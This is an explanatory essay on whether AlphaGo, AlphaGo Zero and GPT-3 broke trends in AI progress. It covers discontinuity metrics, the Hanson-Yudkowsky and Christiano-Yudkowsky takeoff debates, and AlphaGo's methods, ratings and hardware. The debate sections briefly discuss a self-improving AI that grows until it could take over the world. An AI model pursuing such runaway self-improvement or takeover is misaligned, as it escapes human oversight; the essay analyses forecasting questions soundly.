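# Whether AlphaGo, AlphaZero and GPT-3 were discontinuous jumps in AI progress

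## What counts as a discontinuity, and who expected one

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and GPT-3 are AI systems from 2015 to 2020 that people have cited on both sides of a long argument over whether AI will approach and pass human ability gradually or in a leap. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built the first three, which play board games. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 2016. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model, a program that predicts text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects a leap, and AlphaGo is one of his preferred precedents, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The economist Robin Hanson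 does not expect a leap. In an interview published by AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he readily called AlphaGo "a lump", but said it was in keeping with the lumps of the previous seventy years of computing.

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. On the continuous view, AI's ability and its effect on the world will rise, perhaps very fast, along trends that one could extrapolate, with slightly weaker systems preceding each strong one. On the discontinuous view, some systems will leap far past their predecessors, especially near general intelligence, the ability to handle almost any intellectual task. Between 2016 and 2021 there was no takeoff to observe, so both camps looked to Go programs and language models for evidence.

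### Breaks in a trend, speed and surprise

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, put a number on the idea. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, a discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

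years ahead of trend = (new value − extrapolated value) / (old yearly rate)

Suppose the best program at some board game stands at 2,000 rating points and programs have been gaining 50 points a year. Two years later a new program reaches 2,900. The old trend would have given 2,100, so the excess is 800 points, and 800 divided by 50 is 16 years. AI Impacts calls 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and 100 years or more a large one, so this is a moderate one. (If the old trend was exponential, the same sum applies to the logarithms of the values.)

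Suppose instead that programs had been gaining 400 points a year. The trend would have reached 2,800, so the same program, at 2,900 points, would be only three months early. Gaining 900 points in two years is rapid progress whichever trend came before, but it breaks only the slower one. People who argue about takeoff often confuse rapid progress with a break in the trend, partly because a steep enough curve feels like a jump to anyone living through it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes this point about AI that helps to improve AI: each step might be only a little faster than the last, which isn't strictly a discontinuity, but the result could still look much like one.

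Surprise is a third matter, and it depends on the forecaster. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a break that need not have surprised anybody. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. In the late 1950s that speed alone was centuries ahead of the trend for carrying weapons across the ocean. Anyone who had watched rockets gain speed faster than aircraft could have forecast the jump. Superconductors are nearly the reverse case, because a surprising discovery made a smaller jump. Physicists took their standard theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic superconducted at around that temperature. The discovery won a Nobel Prize but put the temperature record only 26 years ahead of trend. The 140-year jump came a year later, from a related compound, when laboratories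 were already working through that family of materials.

Although AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, set off much of the later enthusiasm for deep learning, AI Impacts found that it produced no ten-year discontinuity in image-recognition error. However, AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to extrapolate from. Yudkowsky expected jumps in general, but in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) he admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

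The measure depends a good deal on judgment about which curve to fit and which metric to use. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of trend if one expects ship sizes to grow linearly or exponentially. But earlier warship sizes fit a hyperbola rather well, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and on that curve Grace puts the same ship 11 or 13 years ahead. The choice of metric can matter even more. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was some 2,000 years ahead of trend in the time needed to send 140 characters, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Both problems arise with AI, where one can usually find several metrics for a system and several curves for each metric.

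AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to book production. Twenty of them contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 contained at least one of a century or more. Many of these jumps came from messy data, so the group called a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation. Of the 88 discontinuities, 20 were robust, and 14 of those were large. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust discontinuity. The biggest modern one came from nuclear weapons, at about seven thousand years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive.

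These rates are high because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they treat the 32% as a rough upper bound for technology in general. On average, only 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities. So a big jump on one AI benchmark would be unusual, but someone who holds the continuous view can accept that one could happen.

### Elo ratings, loss and perplexity

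Most of the argument about the game-playing systems uses Elo ratings, a scale that chess organisations developed to rank players. The gap between two ratings gives the score that the stronger player should expect. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With no gap the expected score is 50%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%. In the invented example above, the new program was 800 points stronger than the program the trend predicted, and it would take 99% of the points from it.

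Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, and a 200-point gap means the same expected score among beginners as among champions. This makes Elo convenient for drawing trend lines over decades, but 200 points may be harder to gain at some levels than at others. A program that already wins 99 games in 100 also needs stronger opponents before anyone can measure its further progress.

Language models have no opponents. A model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, which real text does not permit, because writers are not fully predictable. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

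perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in twenty has a loss of ln 20, about 3.0, and a perplexity of 20, meaning it is as uncertain as someone guessing among twenty equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so when loss falls from 3.0 to 2.9, perplexity falls from about 20.1 to 18.2. A straight-line decline in loss is therefore a curve in perplexity, and the number of years a model is ahead of trend can depend on which measure one extrapolates in a straight line. Neither number shows whether a model can add or translate, so the debate about GPT-3 also draws on scores from particular tasks.

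### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The disagreement predates all of these systems. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in late 2008 in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, which MIRI later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is meant as the sound of something taking off.

Hanson approached the subject through the history of economic growth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson saw AI as another such transition, which would spread through the economy as many people invented and improved many technologies. Yudkowsky objected in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hanson replied that his categories came from growth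 economics, where thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them.

Yudkowsky's own case rested on feedback. Evolution produced brains and brains produced science, but science has not yet redesigned the brain. An AI able to rewrite its own design would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. He compared the difference to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer's speed is constant, distance grows linearly, but if it is proportional to the distance already covered, distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected that when an AI used its growing ability to improve itself, the improvements would peter out below some threshold of ability and run away above it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which he expected the runaway to take weeks or hours rather than years, though elsewhere in the debate he accepted that his argument would hold just as well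 if it took two years.

In *What Core Argument?*, a post near the end of the debate, Hanson estimated that a single AI would have to grow by some twenty orders of magnitude in about a week to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. He did not find this credible. In real economies, he wrote, dozens of factors speed each other up, but diminishing returns slow them down, and the result is nearly always plain exponential growth. Yudkowsky said the figure did not reflect his view. He had in mind some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth from there to advanced nanotechnology, and more after that.

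Their dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence consists of, which game-playing programs could test. Hanson thought that minds, like economies, owe most of their power to accumulated content, meaning many modest innovations built up under competition. If he is right, a strong program in any field should need a lot of knowledge specific to that field, gathered by many people. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, a matter of deep insights into how to learn. On his view, someone with a simple general design should occasionally be able to build a winning program without that accumulated knowledge.

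Reviewers of the debate have not agreed on a winner. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the incidental predictions each man made and finds that Hanson probably did a little better. Yudkowsky later thought that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been, because so little architectural complexity was necessary and systems improved so fast with more computing power. He also conceded that an AI might now reach interesting human-level abilities without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. In 2008, a program that could not redesign itself was little evidence about foom, but AlphaGo became relevant once he no longer thought fast gains depended on self-improvement.

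### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's objection

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), took over as the leading advocate of the gradual side with a 2018 essay called "Takeoff speeds". His test for a "slow takeoff" was whether world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the present doubling time as about 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years means about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth at more than six times the present rate. Doubling in one year means 100%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, but gave a fast one about one chance in three.

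He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world nearly as much. Both steps assume that developers will be trying hard to make AI useful, so they will find any easy and valuable improvement early. This implies that a landmark system will have close precursors on any metric that people were seriously trying to raise. It implies much less about metrics that few people cared about. A defender of the continuous view can fairly point to neglect to explain a jump on one of those, but risks using the same explanation to excuse every jump.

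In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage. He was willing to grant that some slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He argued that a precursor can contain 95% of the ideas and have almost none of the impact, just as chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He wrote that in some regions of the space of possible designs, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side." One of his examples was AlphaGo, which he said contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go.

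A nuclear chain reaction is the clearest example of the claim. Its growth depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Yudkowsky compares factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by a fifth of a percent. After ten thousand generations, the reaction with the lower factor has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while the other has grown about 22,000-fold. An engineer who measured only the multiplication factor would report smooth progress.

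Christiano responded to the chimpanzee argument that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness from the start. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are of little use because they are not general, and that the human case proves some designs gain generality all at once. It does prove that such designs exist, but neither man could tell from the history of apes whether engineers would find one before or after a long run of weaker but still valuable designs.

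The four-year test is also difficult to use because it measures world output. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend right up to the end, because regulators and slow-moving institutions limit AI's effect on the economy. If he is right about institutions, the test could fail even if AI had improved smoothly on every benchmark. Elo ratings and perplexity measure ability at a task, and none of the four landmark systems came close to doubling world output, so these systems are relevant to Christiano's forecast only as evidence about the reasoning behind it.

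### Why one game might matter

A jump in Go could shift a reasonable person's view of AI in general, even though Go is far narrower than the economy and a program that plays it can do little else. The simplest way is to count it as evidence of how often AI progress jumps. AI Impacts reviewed arguments about general AI and found none that persuaded it that a large discontinuity was more likely than the very low base rate for all technologies. But it said it would think further jumps more likely if it found at least one substantial discontinuity in recent AI, on a metric that people had already been working to improve. It added that one such case among progress on many fronts would not raise the expectation by much. Selection weakens this evidence further, since people argue about AlphaGo and GPT-3 precisely because they were striking, and few people write about benchmarks that improved gradually,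 as expected.

Yudkowsky has a different reason, which does not depend on counting. He acknowledged in 2017 that AlphaGo plainly lacks whatever makes humans general. By his account, his opponents expect even general AI to improve slowly and field by field, with components from a large market of suppliers. He argued that if they were right, AI without the human kind of generality should not have improved as fast as it did in Go, at a single laboratory.

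Hanson interprets the same event in light of how innovation generally proceeds. He told AI Impacts that some research papers are cited far more often than others, but that the spread looks the same in every academic field, and the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. He takes this as evidence that innovation, in AI as elsewhere, consists mostly of small steps with an occasional larger one. He said that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind about intelligence.

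## AlphaGo, 2015–2016: how far ahead of the Go trend it was

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 80. Both games have too many continuations for a computer to search them all. Chess programmers dealt with this by writing formulas that score a position, so that a program could stop looking ahead after a certain number of moves. Nobody had written a good formula for Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but eighteen years later no program had beaten a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a head start.

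AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in a secret match in October 2015. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Whether this was a jump depends on how strong earlier programs were, how fast they had been improving, and how much of AlphaGo's strength came from bigger computers.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, such a program plays thousands of fast, partly random games, called rollouts, from that position to the end and counts how many each side wins. It stores the results in a tree of possible moves and runs more rollouts on the branches that have done well so far. With unlimited rollouts, the method would arrive at perfect play, but in practice rollouts are often a poor guide to who is winning.

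AlphaGo kept the search tree and added two deep neural networks. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible ones. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search depends less on rollouts. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained the networks in stages, as they describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016).

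The team began with 29 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, all by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, near the top of the amateur scale. They trained a 13-layer network to predict the human player's move, which took about three weeks on 50 GPUs (processors that run neural networks much faster than CPUs do). The network got 57% of unseen positions right, compared with 44% for the best published result from any other group. The team also trained a much cruder predictor for rollouts. It was right only 24% of the time, but it picked a move in 2 microseconds instead of the larger network's 3 milliseconds.

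Next came self-play, which means training a program on games against itself. The researchers copied the policy network and had the copy play randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games they adjusted its weights, written ρ, by an amount proportional to

z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to move a in position s, and z is +1 if the player who made the move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Every move in a won game becomes a little more likely, even the bad ones, but over more than a million games good moves turn up in wins more often than bad moves do. After one day of this the new network won over 80% of its games against the original. With no search at all it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which was running 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network that had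 learned only from human games had won 11%.

When the team trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. So they generated 30 million new self-play games and trained the network on a single position from each. It then evaluated positions almost as accurately as rollouts by the strong self-play network, using 15,000 times less computation.

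During a game, each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + bonus, with the bonus proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have passed through the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of visits. If the policy network gives a move 40%, its bonus starts out proportional to 0.4 and falls to a tenth of that after nine visits. The search therefore begins with moves that a strong human might play and relies increasingly on the simulation results. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the outcome of one fast rollout, then updates Q and N for every move on the path. When its time is up, it plays the move with the most visits.

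The final program used the policy network that imitated humans. It worked better in the search than the stronger self-play network did. Silver and colleagues wrote that this was presumably because people choose among a range of promising moves, while self-play settles on a single best one. The self-play network contributed through the value network.

### Results against programs and people

DeepMind held a tournament with about five seconds per move and rated the players on an Elo scale anchored to Fan Hui's existing rating. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs.

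| Player | Hardware | Rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | – | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui | – | professional 2 dan | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | – | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 6 dan on KGS | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 6 dan on KGS | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 2 dan on KGS | 1,298 |
| GnuGo | 1 CPU | 5 kyu on KGS | 431 |

(Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan. One rank is worth about one stone of head start. Professionals have their own dan scale, with much smaller steps.)

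A score of 99.8% is a poor measure of a gap because one more loss would have changed the estimate considerably. DeepMind therefore also gave the other programs four handicap stones, and AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. Under the rules DeepMind used, four stones amount to three free moves. A 77% score corresponds to about another 210 Elo points, or 0.9 stones at DeepMind's rate of 230 points per stone, which makes AlphaGo nearly four stones stronger than Crazy Stone. This is close to the 4.2 stones implied by the 961-point gap in the table.

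Fan Hui played the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines. AlphaGo won all five formal games, in which each player had an hour plus some overtime, but lost two of five faster informal games. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, but the combined score of 8–2 is a better measure of AlphaGo's strength in October 2015 than 5–0. It implies a lead of about 240 Elo points over a professional of modest rank.

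Lee Sedol, a professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, was a much harder opponent than Fan Hui. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul, but the program had changed since it played Fan Hui. Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published ten days before the match, reported that DeepMind was trying to improve every part of the program and had hired Fan Hui to help. Brundage put Lee at around 3,500 on the same scale. A 4–1 score against a player of that strength suggests a rating of about 3,740 for AlphaGo, though five games are a small sample.

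### Computer Go before AlphaGo

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, the most useful survey of the earlier trend, Grace (2013) found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Faster hardware seemed to account for roughly half of that gain. Doubling a program's computing power added around 100 Elo points, and less with each further doubling. Individuals, pairs or university groups had written nearly all the programs.

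The average rate of progress was steady, but progress from year to year was uneven. Until 2000, the program that won the annual Ing Cup then played talented teenagers of about 6 dan, and the sponsors offered bigger prizes for winning with smaller head starts. The smallest head start that a program had won with fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and did not change during another three-year period.

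The old figures are also unreliable. Programs seldom entered human tournaments, and people who knew a program's weaknesses could beat it even after giving it an enormous handicap. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, very strong players in the late 1990s won after giving programs 25 to 30 stones. But computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* reports that at the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals gave only 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading program, and two of them lost. The page rates Handtalk at about 6 kyu on that evidence. Using the 30-stone games instead would give the programs of that time a far lower rating and make the trend steeper.

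According to computer-go.info, extra processor power did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Chess programs could use it to look further ahead, but Go programs had no search method that benefited much. UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search introduced in 2006, did benefit, because many processors can run simulations in parallel. By 2009 programs were holding low dan ranks on KGS, where thousands of games against people make the ratings more trustworthy. From then until 2013 Zen, one of the best programs, gained close to one dan a year. By 2015 Zen and Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan, which made them strong amateurs, but they were still about a thousand points below Fan Hui on DeepMind's scale.

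Neural networks entered computer Go about a year before AlphaGo's match. A University of Alberta course timeline lists two papers on predicting expert moves with deep networks, one from DeepMind in December 2014 and an independent one from the University of Edinburgh in February 2015. Others soon combined such networks with tree search. A team of one or two people at Facebook built darkforest, whose best version had reached a solid 5 dan on KGS by early 2016. Brundage noted that this was a gain of two or three ranks in a few months. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks added, briefly held 7 dan.

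This is roughly what the continuous view predicts, since programs similar to AlphaGo but weaker existed and were improving quickly. But none was close to it in strength. The best was perhaps one stone stronger than Crazy Stone, and it reached that rank three months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

### The claim of a ten-year lead

On the day of the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue and self-driving cars, was a sign that little time might remain before general AI. He was struck by how AlphaGo had learned. Chess-style search works badly in Go, and human masters rely on intuition, which they learn using brains that evolved for other purposes. A neural network could now do something similar, and a single DeepMind design had already learned to play many old video games. Yudkowsky inferred that human intelligence might be less complicated than people had assumed,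 and that existing algorithms might be touching on its basic principles. Before AlphaGo appeared, he had privately named a neural Go program far above the trend as a warning sign. He also thought AlphaGo showed that progress can depart from a smooth exponential even when no AI is improving itself. He suggested watching next for a similar leap in computer programming.

Unlike his point about learning, his point about smooth exponentials depends on a trend line. For that he relied on the DeepMind paper, which he took to say that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. But Silver and colleagues wrote only that victory over a professional was "previously believed to be at least a decade away," and they did not extrapolate a trend. They cited a 2000 survey of game-playing programs, a 2002 survey of computer Go and a 2014 Wired article. Someone who said in 2002 that the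 feat was at least a decade away would have been right.

The Wired article's forecast of about ten years came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone. Coulom knew the field as well as anyone, but other specialists disagreed. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Around the same time, experts at a game-AI gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Brundage complained that the ten-year figure came from cherry-picked and unscientific polling, but his own counterexamples also come from a handful of conversations. Nobody had surveyed the experts properly, so we don't know what most of them expected in 2015.

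In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, about a year later than he predicted. But progress slowed after 2011, as Brundage acknowledged, and someone repeating the extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date. Brundage doubted that any such calculation would have given ten years or more.

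Yudkowsky's figure of a decade is based on how surprised some experts were, rather than on a trend in Go performance. Correcting it doesn't undermine his argument about general-purpose learning, but it does weaken his argument against smooth progress, because AlphaGo was less far ahead of the trend than he supposed.

### Hanson's reply

After arguing with Yudkowsky about this on Facebook, Hanson set out his position at more length. He accepted that a small team working in secret can sometimes improve a product a great deal with one innovation, and he did not think AlphaGo stood out among such cases. National economies grow much more steadily than single firms because they combine the work of many teams that borrow from one another. Hanson thought software with near-human ability at almost every economically useful mental task would be as broad as a nation's economy, whereas a Go program is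 about as narrow as an ordinary product. He concluded that a jump in Go is weak evidence that general AI will arrive in a jump.

Hanson wrote that he would be persuaded by a dataset of software projects in which some class of AI programs showed both unusual breadth and unusually large gains from single innovations. That is a fair request, but no result in Go could satisfy it, because Go is a narrow domain. By that standard, AlphaGo is evidence neither for nor against his view.

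DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo with parts removed show how much each part contributed to the gain. On a single machine, the complete program was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,177 without rollouts, 2,077 without the policy network, and 2,416 without the value network. Each part was worth hundreds of points, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of a few powerful ideas better than Hanson's picture of many modest ones. But the version without a value network was already two stones stronger than Crazy Stone, and it combined tree search with move prediction, an approach that Facebook was also pursuing. The value network, the newest of the three ideas, added the other two stones. AlphaGo also got some of its knowledge of Go from 160,000 human games, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content.

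Yudkowsky could still answer that AlphaGo's methods were general even though the finished program was narrow. DeepMind stressed this generality when contrasting AlphaGo with Deep Blue, whose programmers had written its evaluation formula by hand. Brundage accepted the contrast with some reservations, because AlphaGo's search used hand-crafted features and its designers included people with long experience of computer Go. He thought that progress up to then had been in general methods for building narrow systems, and that general methods for building general systems had not yet produced their equivalent of AlphaGo.

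### Hardware, data and staff

Brundage agreed that AlphaGo was impressive and much stronger than earlier programs. His objection was that people were comparing the best Go program a few individuals could build on modest machines with the best that a large company could build. He thought one should keep track of those as separate trends. The AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 people, among them some of the most expert in the field, and it had a large collection of human games. A leap by such a team should surprise us less, he argued, than if DeepMind had taken its existing video-game program and simply pointed it at Go. (Whether a jump that money and staff can explain should still count as a jump is a further question.)

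The hardware argument is the only one Brundage could support with numbers. DeepMind had tested the same AlphaGo algorithm on different machines at two seconds a move, and its rating ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, it was only a little stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while the most Brundage could find for any of the other Go programs was about 36 CPUs. He also suggested that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, the same algorithm might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. On this view, the size of a jump depends partly on how long the necessary hardware has been available before anyone makes a serious attempt.

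The full set of ratings is less favourable to his case than the two ends of the range:

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Most of AlphaGo's lead did not depend on the huge cluster that attracted attention. Going from one GPU to eight on a single machine added 709 points, 557 of them from the second GPU alone. With only two GPUs, AlphaGo was still some 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about three and a half stones, though the comparison is rough because Crazy Stone was rated at five seconds a move. Going from 8 GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, added 250 points, barely more than one stone.

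Grace's figures and Facebook's program also suggest that hardware alone doesn't explain AlphaGo's strength. If each doubling of computing power adds 100 points, Crazy Stone would have needed eight doublings, or more than 250 times its hardware, to make up 800 points, and more once returns diminished. The largest version of Facebook's program played at about 5 dan with 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo used on a single machine, although it had only 8 CPUs, so the hardware is not directly comparable.

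Brundage mistakenly wrote that AlphaGo outplayed all existing programs even without tree search, which, if true, would have strengthened the case for better algorithms. AlphaGo could still beat them without rollouts, but the version with no search was rated 1,517, about 400 points below Crazy Stone.

He was more accurate about the Lee Sedol match, which AlphaGo won. He extended the relation between GPUs and rating to about five minutes of thought per move and found that extra computation alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level. This assumed steady returns, although the last hundred GPUs in DeepMind's test had added only 28 points. He also expected better algorithms by March and gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

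He wrote that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of schedule on reported performance. He added that it was not obvious whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend that allowed for hardware, data and effort, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

### How many years ahead

AI Impacts' formula can be used to estimate AlphaGo's lead in raw strength. If Crazy Stone in 2015 marks where the old trend had got to, and that trend was Grace's one stone a year, then AlphaGo's lead of 4.2 stones on a single machine was equal to about four years of progress, and its lead of 5.3 stones on the large cluster to about five. Programs' KGS ratings rose slightly more slowly, from 1 or 2 dan in 2009 to 6 dan in 2015, which is four or five ranks in six years. At that pace, AlphaGo was five to eight years ahead in October 2015.

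The version that beat Lee Sedol was stronger. If its rating was about 3,740, it was nearly eight stones above Crazy Stone. After subtracting the few months that had passed, that put it seven to eight years ahead of the trend at Grace's rate, and roughly nine to eleven years ahead at the slower rate. Only the estimate for this version at the slower rate is near Yudkowsky's decade or AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

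It also depends heavily on the assumption that a stone is worth 230 Elo points even among the best players in the world. Under computer-go.info's convention, a professional 9 dan is level with an amateur 9 dan, and so only three stones above Crazy Stone. If we add one more stone for AlphaGo's 4–1 score, the March version was between three and six years early. This conversion is also crude, because it treats the rating systems of different countries and servers as equal when they differ considerably.

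How early AlphaGo appears also depends on where the trend line starts. By Yamashita's projection from 2011, AlphaGo was not early. Go programs fell behind that projection over the next few years, and AlphaGo's jump from their level partly made up for the slow period. These figures can confidently support a lead of no more than roughly four to eight years over the programs of 2015.

No comparable figure exists for a trend adjusted for hardware. Calculating one would require knowing how many of Crazy Stone's CPUs equal one of AlphaGo's GPUs, and Crazy Stone could not use GPUs. It would also require accounting for the computing power DeepMind used for training before AlphaGo played a match. Fitting the networks alone took about four weeks on 50 GPUs, while the older programs, which relied on simulation during the game, needed no comparable computation beforehand. Brundage proposed running Crazy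 Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's and testing Facebook's program against AlphaGo on equal machines. When he wrote, Facebook had taken its program offline, and nobody had published either comparison.

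## AlphaGo Zero, 2017: learning Go without human games

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol began its training on human games. So did its successor, AlphaGo Master, which won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games and was stronger than both.

People in the takeoff debate often call this program AlphaZero, the name of its successor. Christiano and Yudkowsky both did so in 2021, but the Go ratings they argued about come from the AlphaGo Zero paper.

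### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network, while AlphaGo used two. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each move and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its weights start out random, so its first games are nonsense. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it improves from there.

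The program plays against itself, and before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search works much like AlphaGo's but has no rollouts, so it scores each new position using only the network's value. The share of visits each move receives during the search gives a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's own because the search looks ahead.

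The team then trains the network to produce π directly, without searching, and to predict z, the result of the game (+1 or −1). Training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and it has the same form as a language model's loss. The third keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large.

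Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B 10%. The search tries both, finds that A loses a group of stones a few moves later, and ends with 1,100 of its 1,600 visits on B and 300 on A. Training then pushes the network towards 69% for B and 19% for A. In the next similar position, the search starts with B and can use its simulations to look further ahead. The improved network therefore makes the search better, which in turn gives the network better training targets. The loop stays tied to real Go because the network must also predict who won each game, which the rules decide.

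AlphaGo Zero picked the first 30 moves of each self-play game partly at random so that it would train on many kinds of game. A new version of the network replaced the current best version in generating these games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match between the two.

AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, which its search needs to look ahead. Its designers also matched the network to the grid of the board and used the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. But the program had no hand-written features and no examples of good play.

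### Ratings and training times

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months, and at the end of the run it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The final program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

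| Program | Human games in training | Hardware during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | yes, at the start | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| The same network with no search | no | – | 3,055 |

(TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks.)

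The figure of three days can be misleading because DeepMind ran many games at once. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take about nine years to play one after another. A person playing two games a day for sixty years would play about 44,000, so the three-day run contained roughly 110 human lifetimes of games.

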